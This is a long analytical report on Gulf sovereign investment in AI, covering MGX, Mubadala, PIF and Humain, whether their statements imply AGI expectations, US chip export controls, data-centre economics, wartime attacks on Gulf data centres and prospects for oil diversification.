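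On 11 May 2025, two days before Trump landed in Riyadh, MGX's board welcomed the company's investments in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The heads of all three developers had been forecasting AGI or something like it, but Tahnoon bin Zayed, who chaired the meeting, praised MGX for backing technology that contributes to "boosting productivity, enhancing quality of life", according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2025* (2025).

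MGX gave its most specific reason that September, after it had put more money into OpenAI at a valuation of $300 billion. According to the Abu Dhabi Media Office, it cited its conviction in OpenAI's "accelerating product momentum and revenue growth as user engagement deepens". An investor could give the same reason for buying into a video-streaming service. OpenAI already had users and revenue, so the board could count them without forecasting AGI. The $300 billion valuation makes sense only if growth continues for years, but selling subscriptions and office software for long enough might justify it.

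MGX gave similar reasons in 2026. In February Tahnoon cited "growing evidence of outsized revenue and productivity gains in AI-exposed industries", according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s first board meeting of 2026* (2026). MGX had just joined a $20 billion round for xAI and co-led a $30 billion round for Anthropic, the latter because of MGX's "long-term conviction in Anthropic's positive trajectory". In May MGX expressed conviction in OpenAI's growth and its "long-term role in shaping the future of AI", according to Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s second board meeting of 2026* (2026). That phrase could include AGI, but people once described Microsoft's role in the future of software in much the same way.

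Later in May, MGX joined Anthropic's next funding round, of $65 billion. According to The National (2026), MGX said it was excited to support the company's safety research, computing capacity and products. Safety research matters most to people who expect very capable AI, but MGX may only have been repeating Anthropic's own account of how it would use the money.

The company's chief executive, Ahmed Yahia Al Idrissi, made the strongest claim in October 2026. According to Al Bayan, he said that the supply of intelligence no longer held back human progress, and that humanity was on the threshold of advances beyond anything it had imagined. This could describe AGI or even superintelligence, but he spoke of abundant intelligence as already here, so he gave no date for its arrival.

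At the same meeting, the board discussed using some of MGX's holdings to pay its investors cash early. Directors who were sure that AGI would soon multiply the value of those holdings would have had a reason to keep them. But outside investors expect payments, and MGX bought more Anthropic shares when the company went public the following month.

MGX has a commercial explanation for backing three competing companies. According to Semafor, its investment chief thinks OpenAI has the advantage with consumers, Anthropic with businesses and xAI in robotics. On this view, AI is several markets, each with its own leader. That fits poorly with AGI, because a system that could do most intellectual work would suit both consumers and businesses, and might control robots too. The three companies would then be competing for the same customers, and MGX would own shares in at least one that lost.

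Ali Osman, who runs MGX's AI investments, said in April 2025 that AI would "revolutionise the way we create value in the economy" and that companies built around AI became profitable "a lot quicker" than others. MGX was putting $1 billion to $2 billion into each deal and could invest up to $10 billion a year, Pasquali (2025) reported in *Abu Dhabi AI chief bullish over future investment*. In February 2026 Osman predicted that the generative AI market would be worth $700 billion in five years, well above other forecasts, according to EnterpriseAM.

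That figure would be strangely low for someone who expected AGI by 2029. It is about 2% of the $32 trillion of output that Alswaha attributed to the world's labour force, and under OpenAI's definition, AGI would outperform people at most of that work. Competition could keep the price of AGI far below the wages it replaced, so Osman's forecast doesn't rule out AGI by 2029. But he was raising money for an AI fund, so he had good reason to mention a bigger market if he expected one.

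### Mubadala's case for scarcity

Mubadala gave a different reason for investing. Its deputy chief executive, Waleed Al Mokarrab Al Muhair, told the Milken investment conference in California in May 2025 that the fund had recognised early that energy-intensive AI networks would be hard to build, and that this difficulty could lead to big profits. The Circuit's *Mubadala poured money into AI because it saw problems to fix* (2025) reports that the fund had by then invested billions.

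Investors that already have power, land and buildings can charge more for them when others run short. They can profit as long as AI developers keep buying, even if the developers are wrong about what they are building, so Mubadala could profit from Altman's belief in AGI without sharing it.

Mubadala's chief executive, Al Mubarak, seems to think highly of existing AI. In April 2025 he said that he no longer attended any investment committee without an AI system taking part. The system had no vote, but Mubadala would decide at some point whether to give it one, Pasquali reports. Two weeks later MGX introduced its own AI board observer, Ain, which listens to directors' discussions and makes recommendations. But Al Mubarak was talking about a tool Mubadala already used, and he did not say what he expected of AI by 2030.

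### PIF, Humain and the hunt for customers

PIF launched Humain to develop and diversify the Saudi economy. When Aramco bought into the company in 2026, the two owners said they wanted a "globally competitive, integrated AI ecosystem", according to Abdel Azim. Dawn's *Saudi Arabia stakes $1tr on AI ambitions* (2025) reports that Tareq Amin, speaking at PIF's conference in October 2025, repeated the goal of making the kingdom the third-largest provider of AI infrastructure, after the United States and China. He called the ambition "really, really massive".

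PIF has nevertheless been asking its companies to rely less on state money. Kurt Davis Jr, a debt and capital adviser at the consultancy Alvarez & Marsal, said the fund had been explicit about this (Hancock, *Saudi AI giant races to fund data center expansion*, 2026). Humain has therefore been preparing to list its shares and trying to raise a $2.5 billion fund for data centres. In November it signed $667 million of financing deals with Infra, a Saudi infrastructure fund (Arab News, *Humain, Infra sign $667m financing deals to expand Saudi AI infrastructure*, 2026).

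A government convinced that AGI was three years away might want to protect Humain from this discipline, since no other project would matter as much. But it might not be able to, because falling oil income limits what PIF can spend on anything.

Humain invests in other companies partly to find users for its own data centres. "We don't do passive investments," Amin said. Hancock reports that Amin would back only companies that commit to using Saudi data centres for some of their computing or to employing people in the kingdom. Applying that rule involves forecasting how many chips a company will rent, but not forecasting AGI.

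In November 2025, Humain and Elon Musk's company xAI agreed to develop more than 500 MW of computing in Saudi Arabia and to offer xAI's Grok models there. Humain then invested $3 billion in xAI's last funding round before the rocket company SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, and Humain's stake became SpaceX shares. In announcing the investment, Humain cited "long-term equity upside", and its chief executive, Tareq Amin, said the purchase reflected "conviction in transformational AI".

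Companies use "transformational AI" for almost any AI they want to sell, so the phrase doesn't necessarily mean AGI. Humain gave no date and didn't mention AGI or superintelligence, despite Musk's early forecasts. The merger also made the investment less of a bet on AGI, because the value of the shares Humain holds now depends on rockets and satellites as well as Grok.

The announcement that does mention AGI concerns Luma AI, a California start-up whose models generate video for film studios and advertising agencies. Humain led Luma AI's $900 million funding round in November 2025, during the crown prince's visit to Washington. In a subheading of their joint release, the two companies promised that the new money and computing would speed up "Luma AI’s path towards Multimodal AGI". "Multimodal" means the AI works with images, video and sound as well as text.

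Luma most likely wrote the release's AGI language. The release does not name its author, but Business Wire, which distributed it, lists it with Luma's other news, and the language appears in the description of Luma as "building multimodal AGI". Humain evidently approved the wording, since the release includes a Humain press contact, a legal disclaimer in Humain's name and a quotation from Amin. Amin spoke of "multimodal intelligence" instead.

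The subheading connects Humain's money to AGI more directly than any other statement these investors have endorsed. But it gives no year, and it defines multimodal AGI as AI that can "simulate reality and help humans in the physical world". A good robot or a very good video model might meet that definition without being able to do most intellectual work.

Luma was also to become a customer of Project Halo, a 2 GW cluster that Humain planned to build. Luma took the first 100 MW from Humain's joint venture with AMD, according to Middle East AI News' *Luma AI secures $900M in Series C round led by HUMAIN*. Some of Humain's investment will presumably return as payments for computing, so Humain had a reason to fund Luma even if it thought multimodal AGI was only a slogan.

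### What a gigawatt has to earn

An investor can be counting on AGI without mentioning it in a press release. One way to check is to work out how much a data centre has to earn and whether it could earn that without AGI.

No price for Stargate UAE is public. AMD and Humain's plan of up to $10 billion for up to 500 MW implies $20 billion per gigawatt, but estimates for sites full of Nvidia's newest chips are usually higher. The example therefore assumes that 1 GW costs $50 billion and that the chips earn money for five years before newer ones make them uncompetitive. The owner then needs $50 billion ÷ 5 = $10 billion a year, after paying for electricity and staff, to recover the cost.

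A more careful calculation gives a similar answer. If $35 billion goes on equipment that lasts five years and $15 billion on buildings and power systems that last twenty, and the owner wants a 10% annual return, the site has to earn about $11 billion a year. At $20 billion per gigawatt, all these dollar figures would be 60% lower.

Cheap energy, which Gulf officials often mention, makes little difference to this sum. A site that draws 1 GW all year uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours. Paying 5 cents per kilowatt-hour instead of 10 would save about $440 million, less than a twentieth of the $10 billion. Customers probably value getting a whole gigawatt soon more than the low price.

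The table covers the same $50 billion site from the start of 2027 to the end of 2031. The incomes are invented and shown in billions of dollars after running costs. The calculation ignores interest.

| Case | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 | Total | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong, steady demand | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 50 | Breaks even |
| Slower progress, weaker demand | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 35 | Loses 15 |
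| AGI at the start of 2030 triples income | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 21 | 63 | Gains 13 |
| AGI a year later triples income | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 21 | 49 | Loses 1 |
| Income falls by 30% a year | 10 | 7 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 2.4 | 27.7 | Loses 22.3 |

The owner needs to consider AGI only if demand weakens. AGI could then make the investment profitable, provided it arrives in time. A one-year delay turns a $13 billion gain into a small loss, and by 2032 the chips are obsolete. A government that bought chips mainly because it expected AGI would therefore need a fairly exact date for its arrival and would worry a great deal about the timing.

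Falling token prices reduce the site's returns the most. A set of chips can produce only a limited number of tokens, so when the price drops, the owner earns less unless better software gets more tokens out of each chip. If prices fell 30% a year, the site would have to earn $18 billion in its first year to recover its cost. AGI could raise demand, but it might not improve returns, because several developers might sell it cheaply or it might help design new chips that make the old ones obsolete early.

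### From spending to belief

An owner could sensibly order this data centre because it expects AGI in 2030 or because it expects ordinary AI to sell well. It could also do so with no view about AI, if a customer has agreed to pay $10 billion a year until 2031. The order would look the same in each case, so its size alone is weak evidence of what the buyer believes.

Buying shares in AI developers is just as ambiguous a sign of whether an investor expects AGI. Suppose an investor thinks a $1 billion stake has a 10% chance of being worth $20 billion because of AGI, and will otherwise be worth nothing. The stake's expected value is $2 billion, twice what it cost, so it is a good purchase even for someone who considers AGI unlikely.

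A state investor can also profit when optimistic buyers push up the price of its stake, whether those buyers expect AGI or more revenue. Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion to $965 billion between the two rounds that MGX joined in the first half of 2026. Varghese's *From data centres to $20b Anthropic gain* reports that MGX had an unrealised gain of about $20 billion on its stake by 19 November.

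The length of customers' contracts would help show which of these beliefs an owner holds. An owner who expects AGI in 2030 should want contracts that end in 2029, so that it can raise its prices when demand jumps, while one who fears falling prices should want contracts of five years or more. MGX expected the companies in its portfolio to have more than 8 GW under contract by the end of 2026, but without the contract lengths, this shows only that they had found customers.

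How the investors split their money between shares, chips and buildings would also be evidence of what they expect. Buildings and power connections last for decades and can serve several generations of chips, so they suit a patient investor who doesn't know when AGI will come. Chips suit someone who expects high demand within five years. Shares in a developer would gain the most if that developer built AGI and kept its lead.

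Osman expected long-lived infrastructure to take "a majority or a very significant proportion" of MGX's money. He complained that existing data-centre funds were "mismatched in terms of time horizon" and promoted the AI Infrastructure Partnership, a $30 billion venture with Microsoft, BlackRock and others, because it has no closing date. Aletihad's *Tahnoon bin Zayed chairs MGX’s year-end board meeting for 2025* (2025) reports that by December 2025 MGX was also investing in Khazna, the data-centre company helping to build Stargate UAE, and in American sites for Stargate. These choices fit an investor that expects demand for computing to last, whether or not it believes AGI will arrive by 2030.

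Humain's building schedule also suggests that it was not counting on AGI by 2030. In September 2026 it planned 1.9 GW by 2030 and more than 6 GW by 2034, Hancock reports, so over two-thirds of the capacity would come after 2030, the year by which Amodei was almost certain of powerful AI. By November the plan for 2030 had grown to 3 GW, according to Abdel Azim. A company counting on AGI by 2030 would want as much capacity as possible running before then, though shortages of chips, money and power could also explain the slower pace.

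The most useful evidence would be the forecasts that MGX and PIF use internally. If OpenAI's revenue suddenly multiplied in 2029 in those forecasts, for example, that would show that somebody had assumed AGI when valuing the company. Osman's $700 billion figure is the nearest public equivalent, and it seems to reflect expectations of a large software industry.

The investors' public statements may deserve less weight than this section gives them. MGX owns shares in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, which gives the UAE the most private-market exposure to the AI race of any Gulf state, according to Semafor's *UAE ups pre-IPO stake in Anthropic* (2026). An investor who expected AGI soon but could not tell which company would build it would buy these shares, because the winner's returns might cover the cost of all three investments even if the other two companies failed. Such an investor would not need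 to mention AGI in public, and might prefer not to while raising money from cautious institutions.

The timing of MGX's creation supports this argument. Abu Dhabi conceived the fund in 2023, when the developers had far less revenue than in 2025, so some belief about what AI would become must have come before that revenue. That same year, Peng Xiao, who now sits on MGX's board, was apparently forecasting AGI within a decade.

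The rest of MGX's portfolio suggests a less dramatic belief. MGX has also invested in the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, TikTok's American business and the data software company Databricks. None of these is an obvious way to profit from AGI, but all were large deals that few investors could join. In February 2026, according to Bloomberg's *MGX Said to Near Investment in Anthropic’s $20 Billion Fundraise* (2026), MGX was discussing investing "hundreds of millions of dollars" in Anthropic, out of a budget of up to $10 billion a year. Amodei was then forecasting that powerful AI was a year or so away. An investor who believed him would have wanted a much larger share, although Anthropic may not have been willing to sell one.

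## How far did the need for American chips shape what officials said?

Neither Abu Dhabi nor Riyadh could buy the best American chips without the US government's permission, though Abu Dhabi needed only money to buy shares in OpenAI and Anthropic. To get the chips, their officials had to convince Washington that the chips would stay out of Chinese hands and that the projects would serve American interests. That need explains most of what they said about security and perhaps some of their silence about AGI, but much less of their economic case, which they had been making at home for years.

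### From chip limits to licence-free access

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, controls exports of sensitive American technology. To sell advanced AI chips to a country under these controls, a company must apply for an export licence and tell BIS who will receive and use the chips. BIS can refuse the licence, limit the number of chips or attach conditions. Saudi Arabia and the UAE already faced this requirement when the outgoing Biden administration issued its "diffusion rule" in January 2025. The rule sorted countries into three tiers, placed both states in the second, and limited how many chips countries in that tier could import.

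Sheikh Tahnoon went to Washington that March and met Trump, the commerce and treasury secretaries, and the heads of several technology companies. In *Sheikh Tahnoon in Washington* (2025), Soliman wrote that the sheikh was probably seeking a special arrangement for the UAE. On 13 May, the day Trump landed in Riyadh, BIS announced that it would not enforce the diffusion rule, according to *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) by the law firm Morgan Lewis. The older licence requirement remained, so the Gulf states avoided a cap on chips but still needed American approval to buy them.

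Reuters reported that week that the two governments had a preliminary agreement to let the UAE import 500,000 of Nvidia's advanced chips a year. G42 would get 100,000 of them, and American companies with data centres in the country would get the rest. Some members of the administration had meanwhile soured on supplying the Gulf at all, according to Semafor's *AI tops Donald Trump’s agenda in the UAE* (2025).

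G42 and Humain waited another six months for their licences. On 19 November 2025, the day after the Saudi crown prince met Trump, the US Commerce Department allowed each company to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips. The approvals were conditional on "rigorous security and reporting requirements", according to the department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports*. G42's allowance was about a third of its yearly share in the preliminary deal. According to Hancock (2026), in *Gulf's $AI Ambitions at Risk*, Humain had said earlier the same day that it planned to buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, so its licence covered about 6% of the planned purchase. The UAE's ambassador confirmed the first delivery of advanced chips in May 2026, a year after the deals.

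BIS went much further for the UAE in July 2026. The Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) sets out who in the country can now receive advanced AI chips and on what terms.

| Recipient in the UAE | Treatment since 10 July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No licence needed |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI | No licence needed |
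| G42 and its cloud company, Core42 | No licence needed until 6 April 2027 |
| MGX | Licence needed, but BIS intends to "favorably review" applications |
| Others, including state-owned companies not on the list | Licence needed, unless BIS adds them to the list |

G42 and Core42 have to "become U.S. companies" by April 2027 or apply again. Morgan Lewis points out that the rule does not define the phrase. The requirement is odd for G42, which the Commerce Department had called the UAE's "national AI champion" a year earlier. It also gives Peng Xiao a reason to keep wording his statements to suit Washington after getting the chips.

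Saudi Arabia did not get the same treatment as the UAE. The UAE joined a group of countries that includes NATO members and other allies, and it is the only member outside the multilateral export control regimes, according to *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026). In October 2026, Humain and Nvidia announced plans for about 27,000 more chips, far fewer than the 600,000 of the year before.

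The US government could still tighten the terms. Combs (2026) reported in *After Jensen Huang's resignation, US Commerce finalises AI export rule* that the Commerce Department finalised another AI export rule in mid-November. That month, senior members of Congress from both parties pushed for chip controls in the annual defence bill, although Hancock notes that the executive branch decides on licences.

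### What the two states promised

American officials worried that someone could smuggle chips from the Gulf to China, or that a Chinese company could rent time on chips in the Gulf through an intermediary. Guards and inventories help against smuggling, but they don't show who is using a data centre from abroad.

The UAE first responded with the "Regulated Technology Environment", a set of physical and digital security rules for organisations that receive American chips. Al Otaiba told Washington readers in May 2025 that it would involve regular audits, third-party checks and "active oversight by both nations' governments". When the November licence arrived, G42 was to operate its chips under this system, which it had developed and the Commerce Department had approved, according to the Kenyan newspaper The Star (2025).

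G42 has also been testing a system that uses cryptography to track every token and task on its clusters, so that American officials can check who is using the clusters. The UAE Embassy's *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership* quotes Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, welcoming the system as a voluntary step. If it works as described, it would address remote use better than an audit of the building. But the embassy calls the system a pilot and has an interest in describing it favorably.

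Both states also gave up Chinese suppliers or said they would. The UAE was phasing out ties with Huawei and ByteDance by April 2025, and G42 had sold its Chinese investments, according to Soliman. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in 2024 under an agreement that set binding rules on security and export controls and was developed with the American and Emirati governments. Peng Xiao said in Davos in January 2026 that G42 had spent more than two years establishing that it could be "a reliable and trusted partner". By his account, the effort to win over Washington began well before Trump's second term.

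Tareq Amin made a similar promise for Humain in October 2025, three weeks before its licence. He said he had given American officials detailed guarantees, including one that Humain would not buy from Huawei. Bloomberg's *Saudi AI Chief Vows to Avoid Huawei Tech* (2025) quotes him as saying, "In our case, I will never do that." The promise covers only one company's purchases, so it is compatible with the wish of Khalid Al-Falih, then investment minister, to keep the kingdom's options open. The Emirati ambassador, Al Otaiba, has been firmer. "We are not hedging," he says on the embassy's page, adding that the UAE made a choice and is "doubling down on it".

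The Emiratis also offered money, including the matching investment in American data centres that they promised in May 2025. MGX was preparing to put $7 billion into OpenAI's Stargate sites in the United States even before the tour, Soliman wrote. When the Bureau of Industry and Security relaxed export controls for the UAE in July 2026, it said the country had reaffirmed the matching commitment (*Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE*, 2026).

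### The dispute in Washington

The licences for G42 were contentious partly because the company might serve Chinese customers. A former Commerce Department official told Freifeld that the July rule ended that debate within the administration. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, continued it outside the administration, citing reported concerns about diversion to China. She also said that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX had secretly bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a cryptocurrency company linked to Trump's family. MGX had also used that company's digital currency for its $2 billion investment in Binance, according to *Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026).

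If Warren is right that these ties influenced the decision, Emirati officials' public arguments may have mattered less than they appear to. But the ties would not explain the Saudi licence or the Biden administration's approval of Nvidia chips for the UAE.

Placing so much compute abroad would be open to objection even if no chip ever reached China. Chips are scarce, so installing them in Abu Dhabi leaves fewer for Texas. A foreign government could also gain some control over machines on its soil that American companies depend on. The promised matching investment only partly resolves this, because Emirati money can pay for a second data centre in Texas but can't by itself produce the chips to fill it.

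The best argument against giving the need for chips too much weight is that capital and energy are also scarce. Brett McGurk, a former White House official who advises Cisco, one of the Stargate UAE partners, argues that America needs allies with both to win the AI race. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) describes competition with China as a "compute marathon" and says the United States must build both at home and overseas to stay ahead. It assumes that more compute yields smarter AI. It also urges the Commerce Department to publish the security conditions attached to the November licences.

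If the chips will soon run AGI, both objections become much more serious, because a leak to China and dependence on a foreign host would each be more dangerous. If a minister had told Washington in 2025 that Abu Dhabi would host AGI by 2028, he would have given the deal's critics a strong argument. He could have argued instead that America needed Gulf electricity to reach AGI first, but that would have been a risky way to ask for chips.

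### Did they believe it, choose it or borrow it?

If officials said these things because they believed them, they would probably have said much the same before they needed the chips, to audiences with no say over licences, and after the licences came. Their economic arguments fit this pattern fairly well. Vision 2030 and the UAE's AI strategy are older than the chip controls. Omar Al Olama stressed demand when he spoke to investors in Abu Dhabi, and the ministers at the palace session of November 2025 heard about public services. Peng Xiao still talked about exporting intelligence instead of energy after the July 2026 rule, but this is imperfect evidence because G42's approval expires in April 2027.

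Talk of security, alliance and American jobs was concentrated in texts that Americans would read, as we would expect if officials chose these arguments for Washington. Khaldoon Al Mubarak spoke at the palace about AI in daily life, but when he met the US commerce secretary in June 2026, the announcement was about American growth and job creation, according to the UAE Embassy's *One Year After State Visit, Record Trade and Investment Flows Marked* (2026). The Emirati version of the campus announcement also lacks the American version's pledge against diversion. However, the Emirati foreign ministry's own text of the framework, *UAE/US Framework on Advanced Technology Cooperation* (2025), included a promise to meet "robust US security standards".

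Officials also repeated Washington's reasons for approving the chips. In July 2026 BIS cited the UAE's status as a major defence partner, its help during the American and Israeli strikes on Iran, and its commitment to protecting technology. G42 welcomed the decision and referred to "rigorous safeguards" and shared national security interests. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba* (Al Otaiba, 2026) calls the UAE one of America's most steadfast allies "across six presidential administrations". These remarks don't show that anyone was insincere, since an alliance can be both real and convenient to mention.

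It is harder to show that the need for chips kept officials quiet about powerful AI. Peng Xiao forecast AGI in 2023, and no record has been found of him repeating the forecast since the deals, which is consistent with that explanation. But in October 2025, about a month before G42 received its licence, he compared a model to a collection of Einsteins with Altman present. The crown prince told reporters in the Oval Office that computing power would replace jobs the day before the Commerce Department approved Humain's chips. Neither man seems to have thought that bold claims would put the Americans off. Officials were also silent about AGI at home, where they had less reason to worry about a licence, although American diplomats also read Gulf newspapers.

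If Gulf officials were echoing their partners, their texts should repeat unusual phrases that the partners used first. A few do, such as Al Otaiba's statement of May 2025, which closely follows OpenAI's page, and Humain's joint release with Luma. But Abdullah Alswaha spoke of an "intelligence revolution" and Peng Xiao compared AI to electricity before Altman and Huang used similar phrases. Copying alone also would not explain why Al Otaiba's statement has "AI" where OpenAI had "AGI".

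Officials' choice of argument therefore best explains their language about security and alliance, while their beliefs best explain their language about growth and oil. Borrowing explains some phrases but little of the substance. Caution towards Washington is probably part of the reason texts like the ambassador's don't mention AGI. It is a poor explanation for the omission from Emirati and Saudi speeches about public services, where AGI would have been irrelevant anyway.

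### When "Super Intelligence" means AI

From 29 September 2026, a joint American and Gulf text could use "super intelligence" to mean simply AI, without predicting more advanced systems. Trump signed an executive order that day telling federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". Under this usage, the Abu Dhabi app that renews a car's registration would count as super intelligence if it used any AI. *AI by any other name?* (Dickey) reports that the order left existing legal definitions unchanged for now. *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it gave the president's science adviser 60 days to draft a new definition.

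Trump explained the change from "AI" to "superintelligence" in early December by saying, "It's not artificial, it's super," according to Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. Some agencies still write "AI", so the wording of an American text may depend on which office drafted it.

A simple way to check whether a statement forecasts superintelligence is to replace that word with "AI". "The two countries will expand their Super Intelligence partnership" keeps its meaning, so it contains no such forecast. "Superintelligence will arrive by 2030, so the cluster must be ready" stops making sense because AI is already here, so it would count as a forecast no matter whose term it used.

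No Gulf official is known to have adopted Trump's new term. In press reports from October 2026, Peng Xiao and Dubai's crown prince, Sheikh Hamdan, still said "AI". The UAE Embassy used neither term in the title of one announcement that month, *UAE and US Advance Technology Partnership Agenda in High-Level Washington Engagements*. Officials may yet change their wording, since Trump has called people who don't use the new term "the enemy", and G42 needs his government's approval again by April.

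## Have the projects so far made the two economies less dependent on oil?

By early December 2026 there was no sign that the AI projects had made either economy less dependent on oil. Most of the computing capacity announced in May 2025 did not exist yet, and in Saudi Arabia the money to build it still came largely from the state and its oil company. Officials may have been sincere in citing diversification as a reason to spend, and they may yet be right. But diversification is a claim about income, so contracts and construction are evidence for or against it regardless of what officials believed.

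A country depends less on oil when it earns money that would keep coming after a long fall in the oil price. Data centres can provide such money only if their customers pay market prices with money that did not come from oil. Unless residents also get jobs in the industry or skills they can use elsewhere, most of the benefit will go to the owners and their foreign suppliers.

Non-oil GDP, the usual statistic, overstates independence from oil because it counts everything produced outside the oil sector, no matter who pays for it. Suppose Aramco sells $100 million of oil and spends the money renting computers from Humain. Non-oil output rises, but Humain could lose its customer if the oil price collapses. If a hospital chain in Germany rents the same computers instead, Saudi Arabia earns income that does not depend on oil sales.

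### What is running

The first 200 MW of Stargate UAE were due in 2026, but by early December there was no known announcement that they had started. In June, TradeArabia's *Largest AI campus outside of US to open in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reported that the first phase of the campus would be operating by the end of the year. In late October, G42 still expected this but gave no day or month, according to EconoTimes. In mid-November, *Abu Dhabi's 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power* (2026), a company press release on IT Business Net, described the 200 MW as "supposed to be live this year".

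The UAE had received its first advanced chips by May, so some of the machines may be running without an announcement. But there is no public list of users, and EconoTimes points out that Peng Xiao's figure of four billion people is an estimate of potential reach, not a count of customers.

Humain's capacity is even harder to establish. In August 2025 the company planned to open data centres in Riyadh and Dammam in the second quarter of 2026, with up to 100 MW at first, according to Capacity's *How Humain plans to use US chips* (2025). In September 2026 Tareq Amin told Martin that Humain had been "a PowerPoint" a year earlier and that people could now see it for themselves. Humain has presumably opened some capacity, but Amin did not say how many megawatts.

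All the data centres in Saudi Arabia, whoever owned them, had 467 MW of capacity in the first quarter of 2026, up from 68 MW in 2021, according to official data cited in *Saudi's Humain turns to outside investment* (Hancock, 2026). That total is a rough upper limit on what the kingdom's AI projects had built by then, and it is less than a sixth of the 3 GW that Humain alone wants by 2030.

Much of the rest is at an early stage. At Oxagon, an industrial city on the Red Sea, Humain and DataVolt are building a 100 MW data centre that should be available in 2028 (MEA Tech Watch, *HUMAIN and DataVolt begin 100MW AI data centre development at NEOM’s Oxagon*). In October Humain was still looking for a builder for another 100 MW data centre in Riyadh, a contract worth an estimated $1 billion (MEED, *Humain tenders 100MW Riyadh AI data centre*, 2026). A 6 GW campus got its infrastructure contractor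 only in September, under an "early contractor involvement" arrangement (MEED, *Contractor wins 6GW data centre campus infrastructure*, 2026). In such an arrangement, the builder helps to plan the work before the design is final.

Humain's most specific plan is an expansion with Nvidia, announced in October 2026, of up to 84 MW and about 27,000 chips. EconoTimes' *HUMAIN Plans Up to 84 Megawatts of AI Capacity With NVIDIA* (2026) reports that Humain would start installing the first 14 MW in the last quarter of 2026. Another 50 MW, for an unnamed American customer, has a target date of June 2027, and 20 MW for Humain's own cloud business would follow in July or August. The last two phases still depended on final agreements. The expansion equals less than 3% of the 2030 target, and Humain did not say whether it counts towards that target.

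### The war reaches the data centres

In early March 2026, during the Iran war, drones struck two Amazon Web Services data centres in the UAE, and a strike close to a third, in Bahrain, damaged it. Hancock describes this as the first time military attacks directly disrupted the data centres of a major American technology company. Amazon moved customers' work to other regions and expected a "prolonged" recovery. Its cloud services in the Gulf were still disrupted in September, according to Reuters.

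In April, Iran's armed forces threatened Stargate UAE in a video with a map of the supposed site and the caption "Nothing stays hidden from our sight." Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and has been attacked by Iran. There are no known reports of damage to the cluster.

The UAE has since been redesigning the campus. Four of Reuters' sources said it would probably become a network of data centres across the country instead of a single site of ten square miles. Officials were considering interceptors against drones and missiles, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete and underground halls, and might put the most sensitive data inside mountains in the north. The first phase would go ahead at the current site, with some added protection.

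Spreading the machines across separate sites should do little harm to the business Peng Xiao has described, in which the UAE mainly runs finished models for customers, since each site can serve different customers. Training a very large model across them is harder because thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly and work best close together. The new design would therefore suit exporting tokens better than trying to build AGI in Abu Dhabi.

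Company officials mostly said that the war had changed nothing. G42 told Reuters that work was "progressing as planned", but that it kept the details under review for security. The Emirati ministry for advanced technology did not reply. Humain also said that it was on schedule. *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026), in the Saudi business newspaper Al-Eqtisadiah, reports that state-backed companies kept working on the Abu Dhabi campus after taking steps to protect workers at the height of the war. It is unclear whether the redesign will cause delays or how much it will cost.

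The attacks also weaken the case for data centres as insurance against trouble in the oil business. War often raises the price of oil, which partly compensates a producer that can still ship it. The owner of a data centre gets no such compensation, and its customers can move their work to another continent, as Amazon's did. Daniel Benaim, a former American official, called the war an "economic earthquake" for Gulf states that had promoted themselves as safe havens.

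### An oil company as owner

Aramco completed its purchase of 49% of Humain on 1 November 2026. It is contributing about $2.6 billion in cash during the year and some of its own AI and digital assets, according to Arab News' *Aramco closes $2.6bn deal for 49% stake in Humain* (2026).

An oil exporter that wants other industries has to pay for them with oil money at first, because it has little other money, so the oil funding counts less against the projects than it may seem to. Aramco also expects to use Humain's computers throughout its operations, which would give Humain a very large industrial customer, something few start-ups have.

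But both of Humain's owners now depend heavily on oil, so a fall in its price would leave both with less to invest at the same time. And if AI helps Aramco find and pump oil more cheaply, oil becomes more profitable and the kingdom has less reason to move away from it. Omar Al Olama credits AI with savings in energy production, which may have the same drawback.

Aramco's cash will also cover little of the cost of 3 GW of data centres. Amin told Martin that data centres cost $11 million to $12 million per megawatt to build, which makes $33 billion to $36 billion for 3 GW. This probably leaves out most of the chips, because the Riyadh tender comes to about $10 million per megawatt for engineering and construction alone. Reuters puts the total cost of Stargate UAE at $30 billion, or $30 million per megawatt. At that price, 3 GW would cost $90 billion, although Humain would not have to pay all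 of it, because some big cloud companies buy the chips for the buildings they rent.

Humain is therefore seeking outside money, which Amin wants to make up 70% of its financing, with shareholders providing the other 30%. He told Martin that he was getting close to that split and that the American investment firm Blackstone had committed $3 billion. He aims to list Humain's shares in both Saudi Arabia and New York by 2029. Kurt Davis Jr, the adviser at Alvarez & Marsal, told Hancock that a listing then would come "mid-construction", with most of the company's spending still ahead.

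In November, another state fund, the National Infrastructure Fund, which the economy minister chairs, agreed to lend Humain up to $667 million. Money from private investors who could put it anywhere would be better evidence of a viable business. According to *Saudi Arabia Finances the Grid Before the GPUs* (2026), from the investment blog Nexithon Technologies, up to $293 million of the loan is for chips that would fill about 25 MW, and up to $373 million is for substations and power lines that could serve 1 GW. The two sides have not disclosed the interest rate or how much Humain has drawn.

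Building the grid first makes sense, because power lines take years to build and chips lose value quickly. But if customers are slow to arrive, the state will own a 1 GW connection with little attached to it.

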